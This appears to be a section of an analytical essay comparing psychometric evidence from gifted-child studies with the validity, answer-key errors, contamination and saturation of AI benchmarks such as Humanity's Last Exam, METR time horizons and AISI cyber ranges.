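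Special schooling is a harder problem, because if higher scores led to better teaching, some of the high scorers' later advantage came from the teaching. Ninety-five per cent of the 320 had skipped grades, taken college courses early or accelerated in some other way, and Lubinski and colleagues acknowledge that a control group without these opportunities might have done less well. Talent searches also invited children with high enough scores to summer programmes where they could complete a year's high school course in three weeks. Kell and colleagues believe that teaching contributed to the advantage, and reject the idea that exceptionally able children will do well in any school system.

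Universities also select people by their test scores. Applicants to American doctoral programmes typically had to take the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which resembles the SAT. Of the 125 SMPY members who reported a quantitative GRE score, 69 per cent had the maximum of 800, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of all test-takers. People therefore earn doctorates from leading universities partly because they are good at this kind of test. Taleb similarly calls the link between IQ and education circular.

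Patents are less open to this objection because patent offices don't consider test scores, although a good degree still helps people get jobs where they can invent things. The best evidence against it comes from conscripts, who did not volunteer for a talent search. Terviö cites Aghion and colleagues (2023), who found that the share of Finnish men who became inventors rose steadily with their army test score. About 7 per cent of men with the highest visuospatial score were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median.

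### Predicting what one person will do

All of this evidence concerns averages, and a relation that holds at every level of ability can still be of little use for predicting an individual's life. For example, 44 per cent of people in the top 1 in 10,000 have doctorates, compared with 23 per cent of those in the top 1 per cent. If one person is picked at random from each group, only the higher scorer will have a doctorate in 34 per cent of pairs, and only the lower scorer will in 13 per cent. In the remaining 53 per cent, both people or neither will have one.

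Rare achievements are even harder to predict. In Finland, men in the top 1 per cent of army test scores were among the country's top 1 per cent of wage earners in 11 per cent of the years that Terviö examined. That rate is high, but predicting that such a man would be a top earner in a given year would still be wrong eight times out of nine. In SMPY's group of 320, 85 per cent had no patent by age 38, and more than a third had no degree beyond a bachelor's.

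Taleb's criticism is stronger when applied to predictions about individuals. If IQ explains 26 per cent of the variance in an outcome, which is about the most that Brown and colleagues found, knowing somebody's IQ reduces the typical prediction error by only 14 per cent. Slate Star Codex's *Against Individual IQ Worries* (2017) compares a low IQ with a poor childhood. Both are disadvantages on average, but a poor child would be giving the research on family income too much weight if she treated it as a verdict on her own future. A university choosing among thousands of applicants can still benefit considerably from a weak predictor, because the errors average out across applicants.

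### Which ability the scores reflect

Among high scorers, SAT scores at age 12 could correlate with later patents even if differences in score reflected something other than intelligence, such as early teaching, enthusiasm for mathematics or pressure from parents. Each of these could raise a child's score and also lead to a career in engineering.

Some direct evidence suggests that reasoning is involved. Lubinski and colleagues had results for 108 of the children, at about age 13, on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of completing abstract patterns, which schools do not teach. The children averaged 29.0, compared with 21.7 for a sample of 261 undergraduates, so they were exceptional at reasoning as well as at school mathematics. This does not settle whether reasoning is what separates the top quarter of the top 1 per cent from the bottom quarter. Researchers would need to give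 both quarters a hard reasoning test and check whether the scores predicted patents among people with the same SAT score. The Finnish result is encouraging, since the visuospatial part of the army test is based on Raven's matrices. But that part has only 40 questions, and many of the men with the highest score on it would not qualify for SMPY.

The field in which people succeeded also depended on whether their mathematics or verbal score had been higher as children. Lubinski and colleagues sorted the achievements that members had reported by age 23 into science and technology or humanities and arts. Among people with much higher mathematics than verbal scores, 16 of 21 achievements were in science and technology, while among those with much higher verbal scores, 13 of 20 were in the humanities or arts. The numbers are small, but Kell and colleagues found the same division in degrees, occupations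 and creative work at age 38. Even on their weaker score, 94 per cent of the group were in the top 1 per cent, so the division was not due to a lack of the other ability.

A single IQ score would not have shown this division, and the SAT probably understated it because its scale stops at 800. The 21 people who took advanced degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740 in mathematics before they were 13. SMPY also did not test spatial ability when it selected these children, though other studies have found that measuring spatial ability improves predictions of who will go into science and engineering.

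## Audits of the questions in AI benchmarks

Psychologists could compare a child's SAT score with the child's later career. New AI models replace old ones too quickly for decades-long follow-ups. Researchers can instead read a benchmark's questions and check whether the official answers are right and whether a model could find them without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

### A review of 445 benchmark papers

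Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how researchers justify new benchmarks for language models. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a small language model to screen out irrelevant papers, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed these and kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

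Of these papers, 78.2 per cent defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", so only about 41 per cent of all the papers gave a widely accepted one. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4 per cent, a generous count that includes papers that merely suggested their design captured what users want. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other papers had little help in judging whether one model's lead was due to chance.

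The percentages depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. When a second expert coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable than the others, because reviewers can more easily tell whether a paper contains a test than whether a definition is contested.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon, measure only that, choose representative tasks and state the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyze the models' errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of word problems in school arithmetic. GSM8K's makers described the task clearly and wrote the questions from scratch. However, the problems require reading comprehension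 and calculation as well as reasoning, and models do significantly worse on similar, newly written problems. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that anyone who treats the score as a measure of "logical reasoning" should explain how the two are related.

### Human tests given to models

About 38 per cent of the benchmarks took questions from human exams or other existing sources. Models can easily be given these questions, but the evidence for what the questions measure does not carry over to them. For example, one can compare a model's raw score on an IQ test with the norm sample, but the reasons for calling the result intelligence come from studies of people.

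Repeating digits backwards is hard for people because they have to hold the digits in memory. A language model has the digits in its input throughout, so even a perfect score may not measure its working memory. Measurement invariance is therefore likely to fail, as in the example of pupils and lexicographers taking the same vocabulary test.

Exam-setters also leave out abilities they can take for granted in people. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles the same mathematics with larger numbers. Human exams also rarely repeat a question in different wordings, although small changes of wording are known to affect language models.

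### Questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included the benchmark's questions or close variants of them. If a model can solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of all the questions, it will score 68 per cent. Readers cannot tell from the score alone that eight of those points came from memorisation rather than ability.

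Benchmark scores can become inflated without any cheating. Popular benchmarks get copied around the web, and developers who keep trying to raise a particular score end up with methods that suit it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes less innocent cases. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and then used it to advertise the abilities of its o3 model. The two organisations had kept the arrangement secret until then, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had no way to check. Branford and Kraft also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the company had used different models for different benchmarks when it reported results for Llama 4. That practice inflates scores even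 if no questions leak.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reports warnings that exposure to a benchmark's questions can make models seem to generalise better than they do, unless the benchmark's makers protect, update or redesign the questions. The best check is probably to test models on new questions of the same kind. A model that does as well on these as on the old ones has learned something general, even if it learned it from the old ones, much as a student can learn mathematics from past exam papers.

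### The view that a task is a task

One reply to these worries is that a correct solution is correct whether a person or a model produces it. Nobody needs a norm sample to see that a model has worked out the tension in a rope, and someone who wants the tension will not care whether the model found it the way a physicist would.

This seems right for the task itself, provided the model did not simply recall the answer. Norms and invariance matter when someone wants to draw conclusions about other tasks. A law graduate who passes a professional exam can presumably also follow a conversation with a client and notice that a document is missing a page. The exam doesn't test these abilities because nearly everyone who passes it has them. Evaluators have to check each of them in a model. Bean and colleagues add that for many abilities, how the answer is reached matters as much as the answer, and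 matters most for predicting performance on a different problem.

Translation changes the wording of a task and leaves the rest alone, so it partly tests how far the view holds. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 language models the same 250 mathematics problems in eleven languages, and 103 models a translated multiple-choice exam in seven. They fitted a separate IRT model for each language and compared the items' parameters. Difficulty correlated moderately between languages, at about 0.5 on average, with 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Discrimination correlated at only about 0.10.

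An item that separated the models sharply in English was therefore hardly more likely than any other to do so in Swahili. Noisy estimates do not seem to explain this, because when Dhar and colleagues split the models into halves and fitted each half separately, the parameters agreed well within each language. They also found that the shifts in difficulty were concentrated in particular items. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, meaning that an item is harder or easier for one group than the group's overall level would predict.

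Rankings based on many items were more robust. When Dhar and colleagues used difficulty alone to pick half of the multiple-choice items, the models' order on that half matched their order on the full exam almost perfectly. When they also used discrimination, the correlation fell to 0.83 for models left out of the fitting. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may perform better in Telugu. Still, moving a test from people to machines is a much bigger change than translating it, and there is little reason to expect item parameters such as difficulty and discrimination to stay the same.

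### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) notes that by 2025 the best models were scoring above 90 per cent on popular benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI responded with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), 2,500 very hard questions across many academic subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues describe how they built it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Contributors submitted questions with answers, and a computer gave each question to several leading models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, roughly 13,000 questions passed, and human reviewers cut these to the final set.

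The filter makes the benchmark harder, but it does not show why the models failed. A question may pass the filter because it needs deep reasoning, because it depends on an obscure fact, because it has two reasonable readings, or because its official answer is wrong. Questions with wrong official answers are especially likely to pass, since a model that solves them correctly is counted as having failed.

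The effect can be large. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, a rate that would be tolerable in an ordinary exam, and that all of them got through. They would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27 per cent, even if no one had been more careless than usual.

Human reviewers could have removed most of these, but their instructions did not require them to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Makers of ordinary tests can also find errors in the answer key by comparing the answers of strong and weak candidates. If the strongest candidates all choose B and the weaker ones choose the official answer, C, the key is probably wrong. HLE's makers could not use this method on their exact-answer questions, because they kept only those that every model in the trial had failed.

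After the release, the makers offered rewards for finding errors. Scale AI also describes a search for questions that a model could answer by searching the web. Auditors removed those that were easy to find there, and the makers replaced some of them with questions held in reserve.

### Errors in the answer key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, which it conducted with its own literature-search agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about 50 per cent, while the other 20 per cent depended on interpretation. The exam's makers then ran their own check and put the error rate at 18 per cent. Part of the difference may come from how each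 check defined an error, since experts can disagree with a defensible answer.

The exam's physics questions were not much better. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of them and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Questions that only required recalling a fact had already been excluded, so these errors were in questions that require several steps of reasoning.

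In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They judged 668 sound as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The repairs also covered faulty explanations and notation, so the three quarters of questions not judged sound did not all have wrong answers. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the exam, in line with the other audits. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and repair the errors, so the new key may favour the answers models tend to give.

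Errors in the answer key lower a benchmark's ceiling. If 5 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect solver scores about 95 per cent. The table applies the same calculation to the error rates that these audits found, assuming that a model never gives the wrong official answer by accident.

| Answers keyed wrongly | Score of a perfect solver | Score of a model that solves 90% of the questions | Share of that model's "errors" that are right answers |
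|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 31% |
| 18% | 82% | 74% | 62% |
| 30% | 70% | 63% | 73% |

When an exam's answer key contains errors, most of the answers that a strong model is marked down for are actually correct, and this share grows as models improve. A model that scores higher than the percentage of questions with correct keys must have matched some of the wrong answers, either because it made the same errors as the question-writers or because it had seen the key. Wrong keys also shrink the measured gaps between models. If 30 per cent of the keys are wrong, a real difference of ten points appears as seven.

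### Physics questions with corrected answers

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked whether low scores in physics had this cause. Physicists, most of them at Yale, audited questions from six benchmarks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and other models had apparently got wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They blamed the question, the official answer or the grading program in 148 cases and the model in four. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which equals the official answer of (√6/18)P, but the grading program gave it no credit.

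GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE's physics questions rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent after the audit, mostly because the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions. The scores correspond to about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and about 91 out of 116 after it. The auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs, so any faulty question it passed even once in those runs would have stayed in. Nobody knows how the model would have done on repaired versions of the discarded questions.

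The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory, is stronger evidence because the physicists repaired 29 questions, dropped only one, and used the same grader before and after. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent, or about twelve more right answers. The repairs supplied missing assumptions and corrected wrong reference answers and, according to Ansari and colleagues, did not simplify the physics. This suggests that the models could already do most of the physics, at least in well-posed problems with definite answers.

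The audit also increased GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the HLE physics questions from 6 percentage points to 14. The original lead was smaller because the set included questions that nobody could get right.

HLE's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on it in independent testing, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026). A more accurate answer key should raise the highest achievable score and make models' remaining errors more informative. It cannot fix construct underrepresentation, because the questions are still closed-ended academic ones. Phan and colleagues say that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions of that type, but would not by itself show general intelligence or an ability to do research independently.

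### Humanity's First Exam

People assume that someone who can solve research-level physics problems can also count coffee mugs. Intelligence tests rely on the same assumption, since an examiner often starts an older child partway through a subtest and gives credit for the easier items before that point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the assumption holds for AI models, using 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

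The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get all four variants in a group right on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The same five models did this for an average of 86 per cent of the groups, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent.

Requiring sixteen successes would lower anyone's score. If errors were random, a model with 97 per cent accuracy per try would answer correctly sixteen times in a row only about 60 per cent of the time. The models did better because their errors cluster on particular questions, often the same ones across companies. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 failed tries. Some of the failures therefore seem persistent, while others are lapses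 that a second try would correct.

The study does not show that people are more reliable. Four people tried one question from each group, once each and without tools, and answered 90.8 per cent correctly. If their errors were random, they would answer sixteen in a row correctly only about 21 per cent of the time. Human errors may well cluster too, but Kelly and colleagues did not test people on repeated tries or on the variants.

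The choice of questions also limits what the 86 per cent means. Like HLE's makers, Kelly and colleagues kept questions that models had failed, though one failure in four tries by any one of several models was enough. The results therefore show that blind spots exist but are little guide to how often an ordinary user would run into one. As with HLE, the filter also let in bad questions, but Kelly and colleagues caught them before release. An audit removed 115 of the 251 groups that people had found easy, for problems such as ambiguity, wrong answers or variants that had changed the task.

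The comparison with people bears on measurement invariance. People did worst on questions about mathematics and logic and best on questions about pictures, while models did the reverse. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. If that held generally, questions ranked from easy to hard for people would be in roughly the reverse order for models. However, the filter probably exaggerates the effect. Models are very good at arithmetic, so making one fail takes a fairly tricky sum, which people also find hard, whereas a simple picture was enough to make a model fail.

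Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to help. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency on mathematical and symbolic questions fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, but its consistency on pictures fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent. A benchmark of hard text problems tests the kind of thinking that improves with more effort, and can leave a weakness in perception undetected.

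A high score on a hard exam is weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person, because a model may lack the easier abilities that such a score implies in a person. Even the best models can differ in these easier abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet GPT-6.2 Astra was consistently right on 92.4 per cent of the groups in Humanity's First Exam and Fable on 73.7 per cent. Refusals and cut-off answers explain about three points of that gap. The rest comes from wrong answers to questions that most people can answer in a minute or two.

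## Score records of AI models near the top of a benchmark

Even a benchmark with a perfect answer key becomes less informative as AI models improve. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, their scores differ by only a point or two, which could be due to luck. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. A test of 20 questions of average difficulty has the same problem for people with an IQ of 145, because four in five of them would get a perfect score.

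### Two scores one point apart

Suppose one model answers 96 per cent of a 500-question benchmark correctly and another answers 97 per cent, which is 480 questions against 485. If the questions are a random sample of those the benchmark's makers could have written, the standard error of the difference between two scores p and q is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

where n is the number of questions. Here it comes to 1.16 percentage points, so the one-point gap is smaller than its own standard error. If the models' true accuracies were 96 and 97 per cent, the weaker one would do at least as well on a fresh set of 500 questions about one time in five. A one-point gap at this level would reach the usual significance threshold only with about 2,600 questions.

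The formula assumes that the two models answered separate sets of questions. They usually answer the same ones, so only the questions that one solves and the other does not can separate them. A five-question lead is the strongest evidence for the better model when it solves everything the other solves and five more. But if the models were equally able, all five disagreements would favour the same model one time in sixteen, so even this result would miss the 5 per cent significance level.

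Differences in ability are harder to detect from scores near 100 per cent than from scores near 50. The standard error is smaller near 100 per cent, but a given difference in ability also produces a smaller gap in scores there, and the gap shrinks faster than the error. The table takes the difference in ability that separates 96 from 97 per cent on the logistic curve and shows how that difference would appear in the scores on 500 questions of other difficulties.

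| Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.4% | 3.1 points | 2.4 |
| 80% | 84.3% | 2.4 points | 1.8 |
| 90% | 92.4% | 1.8 points | 1.3 |
| 96% | 97% | 1.2 points | 0.9 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 0.6 points | 0.4 |

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems reachable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call this stagnation, because the scores of models that all reach about 30 per cent, for example, may diverge again after a technical advance.

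They gathered benchmarks from developers' reports and highly cited papers, and kept 60 text-only ones with clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards. For each, they divided the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get R, and then calculated

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five models are tied, 0.37 if the gap equals one standard error and 0.02 if it equals two. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

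The figure of nearly half depends on an unusual choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions, n, with its square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on a wide range of subjects, has about 14,000 questions. If its first and fifth models scored 91 and 89 per cent, the ordinary formula would put them more than five standard errors apart, but the index would be 0.77, which counts as high. When Akhtar and colleagues used n itself, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, but the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the figure of nearly half. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot show whether models have reached a benchmark's limit or stalled below it.

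Akhtar and colleagues then compared the index with 14 properties of the benchmarks. Saturation was high in 43 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old and 55 per cent of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when they considered it together with the other properties. The other predictor was size. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a smaller standard error.

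Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of about the same age. Keeping test data private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs private. If privacy halved the saturation rate from 50 to 25 per cent, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall only from two to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

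If a benchmark is valid and every leading model gets nearly full marks, the models have probably mastered the task. But scores can also level off because the benchmark has faults. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best MMLU scores rose from 43.9 per cent in 2020 to between 88 and 93 per cent since 2024. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93 per cent by answering correctly. Lee suggests that the remaining differences between models could be random noise. With 14,000 questions, sampling error is too small to explain a gap of two points, but differences in how models handle the faulty questions could easily explain it.

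### From 8 to 74 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, was meant to replace benchmarks like MMLU. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8 per cent on the full exam in early 2025. Lee gives 13.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini at about the same time, presumably on the text questions only, because o3-mini could not read images. By April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7 per cent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2 per cent for Fable with tools.

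The models clearly improved a great deal, but the 66-point rise is a poor measure of how much. The exam's makers removed exact-answer questions that any of their trial models could solve, so the first scores were bound to be low. Tools such as web search also change what the exam tests, because a model can look up an obscure fact instead of having to know it. And if 18 per cent of the official answers are wrong across the whole exam, as in the makers' check of the chemistry and biology questions, a perfect solver would score at most 82 per cent, only about eight points more than Fable.

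### An item response study of the same exam

Well before scores came that close to the top, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), three Stanford researchers, checked how precisely HLE measures strong models and whether its subject scores measure different abilities. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, they gave 37 models the exam's 513 text-only multiple-choice questions, about a fifth of the total, and kept the 29 models that returned usable answers to at least 95 per cent of them. They left out 85 questions that none of the 29 solved, because these could not separate the models, and fitted the two-parameter model to the other 428.

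HLE sorts its questions into eight subjects, and people often treat the subject scores as measures of separate strengths. If the subjects drew on different abilities, physics questions, for example, would tend to have similar patterns of success and failure across the 29 models. Sharma and colleagues condensed each question's pattern into three numbers and found that the subject labels explained 3.5 per cent of the variation in them. They also simulated hundreds of exams that measured a single ability, and the labels explained 3.1 per cent on average by chance. The real figure would have had to exceed 4.2 per cent to count as evidence of separate abilities.

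In simulations where the exam measured two or three abilities that correlated at 0.8, the test detected them 79 per cent of the time. At 0.9, it detected them only about a third of the time, so the negative result is weaker evidence against abilities that correlate this closely. In another check, questions from the same subject were hardly more alike than questions from different subjects once the general factor had been removed, which also supports the negative result.

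The models' rankings fit a single ability less well. The median correlation between rankings in pairs of subjects was 0.43. The single-ability simulations averaged 0.68, and fewer than one in a hundred produced a median as low as 0.43. Sharma and colleagues conclude that one general factor dominates but that small differences between subjects may exist. Guessing might explain part of the discrepancy. On average, 17 per cent of models answered a question correctly, which is what random guessing would achieve with six options, and the two-parameter model does not account for guessing. Weak models that mostly guess would rank differently in each subject, whatever the exam measures.

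The analysis could also have missed abilities that cut across subjects, such as factual knowledge and reasoning. HLE-Diamond, the refined version of the exam, has a separate score for each. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68 per cent overall and GPT-6 Astra scores 64. Both models score 78 per cent on the reasoning questions, so the whole lead comes from the knowledge questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scores 50.

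The test measured the strongest models less precisely than most of the others. Its information function, which gives the test's precision at each ability level, peaked at θ = −0.35, close to most of the models, and fell steeply above 0, where only the two or three strongest were. A shortage of hard questions does not seem to be the reason, because half the questions had difficulties above 0.41.

The hard questions may have been bad at separating models. Engineering had the highest median difficulty (1.65) and the lowest median discrimination (0.77), while computer science was among the easiest subjects and had the highest discrimination (2.63). The information a question provides depends on the square of its discrimination, so a typical computer science question can provide about twelve times as much as a typical engineering question. A question with a wrong official answer would look much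 like those engineering questions, because hardly any model would give that answer and stronger models would be no more likely to give it.

These estimates are uncertain, partly because 29 models are very few for estimating two parameters for each of 428 questions. Between 14 and 26 per cent of the questions split the models so neatly that their discrimination estimates exceeded 5, and Sharma and colleagues capped these at 5. A question at the cap can count about eleven times as much as the median question, so the shape of the information function depends heavily on the questions with the least certain parameters. Its peak also moved when the researchers started the estimation from different values.

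The study may understate how precisely the exam can measure the best models. The strongest model it tested was Claude Opus 4.7. If newer models solve some of the 85 questions that all 29 tested models failed, those questions will begin to separate strong models from one another. Most models also had to answer within 8,192 tokens, or very roughly 6,000 words, which may have cut off some that reason at length.

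### From floor to ceiling in one generation

HLE scores rose through the middle of the range, but scores on a test made of one long task can jump from the bottom to the top. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, released only that July, failed every attempt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) lists 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault.

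Scores at either end of this scale give little information about a model's ability. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would win twelve times out of twelve about one time in twenty. The results therefore can't rank the two successful models, and they can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol nearly succeeded or made no progress.

Record scores are also weak evidence of how much a model has improved. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one failed step ends the run. A model that completes each step 90 per cent of the time will finish 3 per cent of its runs. At 99 per cent per step it will finish 72 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it will finish 97 per cent. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which reduces this effect, but steady progress on the individual steps can still look like a sudden leap on the full task.

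Counting completed steps can show differences between models that all fail to finish a task. AISI counted steps on The Last Ones, a cyber range with 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished, so a pass/fail score would have rated it the same as a model that completed none.

The test conditions affect what the Zero Energy result means outside the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model had its cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra is good evidence of a large gain in hacking ability, provided both models had these advantages.

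### Too few long tasks

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, has no maximum score. It therefore cannot saturate in the usual way, but its uncertainty grows as models improve. Lee reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

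To find the horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection, the longest of which take people about 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval depends on very few failures. METR calculates the interval by redrawing the tasks at random many times and refitting the curve. If a redraw happens to leave out most of the long tasks that the model failed, the horizon shoots up. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which probably explains why people quote both 14.5 and 12 hours.)

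The choice of curve and tasks adds further uncertainty. METR (2026) explains that the logistic curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. If a model makes careless mistakes on a few of them, the fitted curve slopes more gently. This tends to raise the 50 per cent horizon, so the model can appear able to do longer tasks. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 per cent of the collection, lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent, though it makes little difference for other models.

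In January, METR had already tried to fix the shortage of long tasks by enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. METR published its first figure for Opus 4.6 about three weeks later, but the upper end of that model's interval is more than five times the estimate. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

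Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because METR pays people to do each one. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would set aside several weeks for it. Which of two models has the longer horizon is probably more certain than the length of either horizon, since both models take the same tasks and an unrepresentative set will often shift both estimates in the same direction.

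### Rebuilding the test

The usual remedy for saturation is a harder test. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, which it has to rebuild often. In June 2026, it replaced some of the index's tests with harder ones to separate the leading models better (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By mid-July, the top three models were within three points of one another (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

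The October version changed more. Artificial Analysis replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, dropped three benchmarks and added two, including a set of private coding tasks called FrontierCode 2.0. It also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 60 per cent. It cut CritPt from 70 research-level physics questions to 40 by removing those that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts.

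On the rebuilt index, the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download and run once its developer releases the weights) was 12 points, up from 3 on the old index. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weights, although its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind. The gap could have widened without any change in the models. The old tests may have hidden a real difference, the private questions may have removed an advantage that some models had from training on public ones, or the new mix of tasks may suit the leading companies' models. The total scores cannot show which explanation is right.

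The rebuild changed little at the very top. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55, so the top three were still within three points. Some of the new tests are too small to separate them. On the 40 remaining CritPt questions, GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 72 per cent to 61, a difference of four or five questions, or about one standard error. If both models also solve the 30 dropped questions, they would score 84 and 78 per cent on the original 70, a smaller percentage gap from the same four or five questions.

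The one-point difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the whole index is also smaller than its standard error. HLE-Diamond, CritPt, FrontierCode and a set of 70 scientific tasks make up half of the index's weight. Their sampling error alone gives the difference a standard error of about 1.9 points, if one treats the two models' results as independent. The amount of reasoning a model is allowed affects scores far more, since Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest.

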